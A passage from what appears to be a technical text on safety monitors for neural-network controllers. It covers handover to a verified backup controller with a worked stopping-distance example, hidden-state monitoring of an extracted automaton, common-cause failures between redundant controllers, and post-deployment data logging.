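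Replacing the network's output works when a safe alternative exists. But a ventilator cannot simply stop, and a vehicle cannot stop instantly, so the monitor has to hand control to a backup controller while recovery is still possible. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the vehicle can travel another two metres between checks, so the handover must happen at least 42 metres from the obstacle. Engineers have to prove that the backup controller works from every state in which it might take over. They need no comparable proof for the network, so this arrangement suits networks too large to verify.

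A cautious monitor reduces performance because it takes over often, and the system then gains little from having the network. The proof also relies on a correct model of the brakes and the road. On ice, for example, 42 metres would be far too short.

A monitor can watch the hidden states as well as the outputs. For the leaking interlock, it could raise an alarm when h leaves the range seen in the 15-symbol recordings. The alarm would come on the 15th tick after a fault, 54 ticks before the machine restarts, even if nobody had suspected a leak. But such a monitor would also raise alarms for harmless states missing from the recordings, and each alarm needs a safe response.

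Adding a second controller multiplies reliability only if the two fail independently. Suppose each fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects both, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁷. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams. An automaton extracted from the network is even less likely to fail independently, because it is meant to copy the network. A simple backup with its own proof is a better candidate, though it may still share a sensor or a power supply with the network.

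EASA expects operators to record data after deployment to check whether the design assumptions still hold, with thresholds for action. For a system that relies on an automaton, useful data would include any transition that the automaton lacks, the longest time spent in each state, and the frequency of each input. If a PAC guarantee assumed that a third of inputs were ticks and 99% of the logged inputs are ticks, engineers should withdraw the guarantee even if the network has made no visible error.
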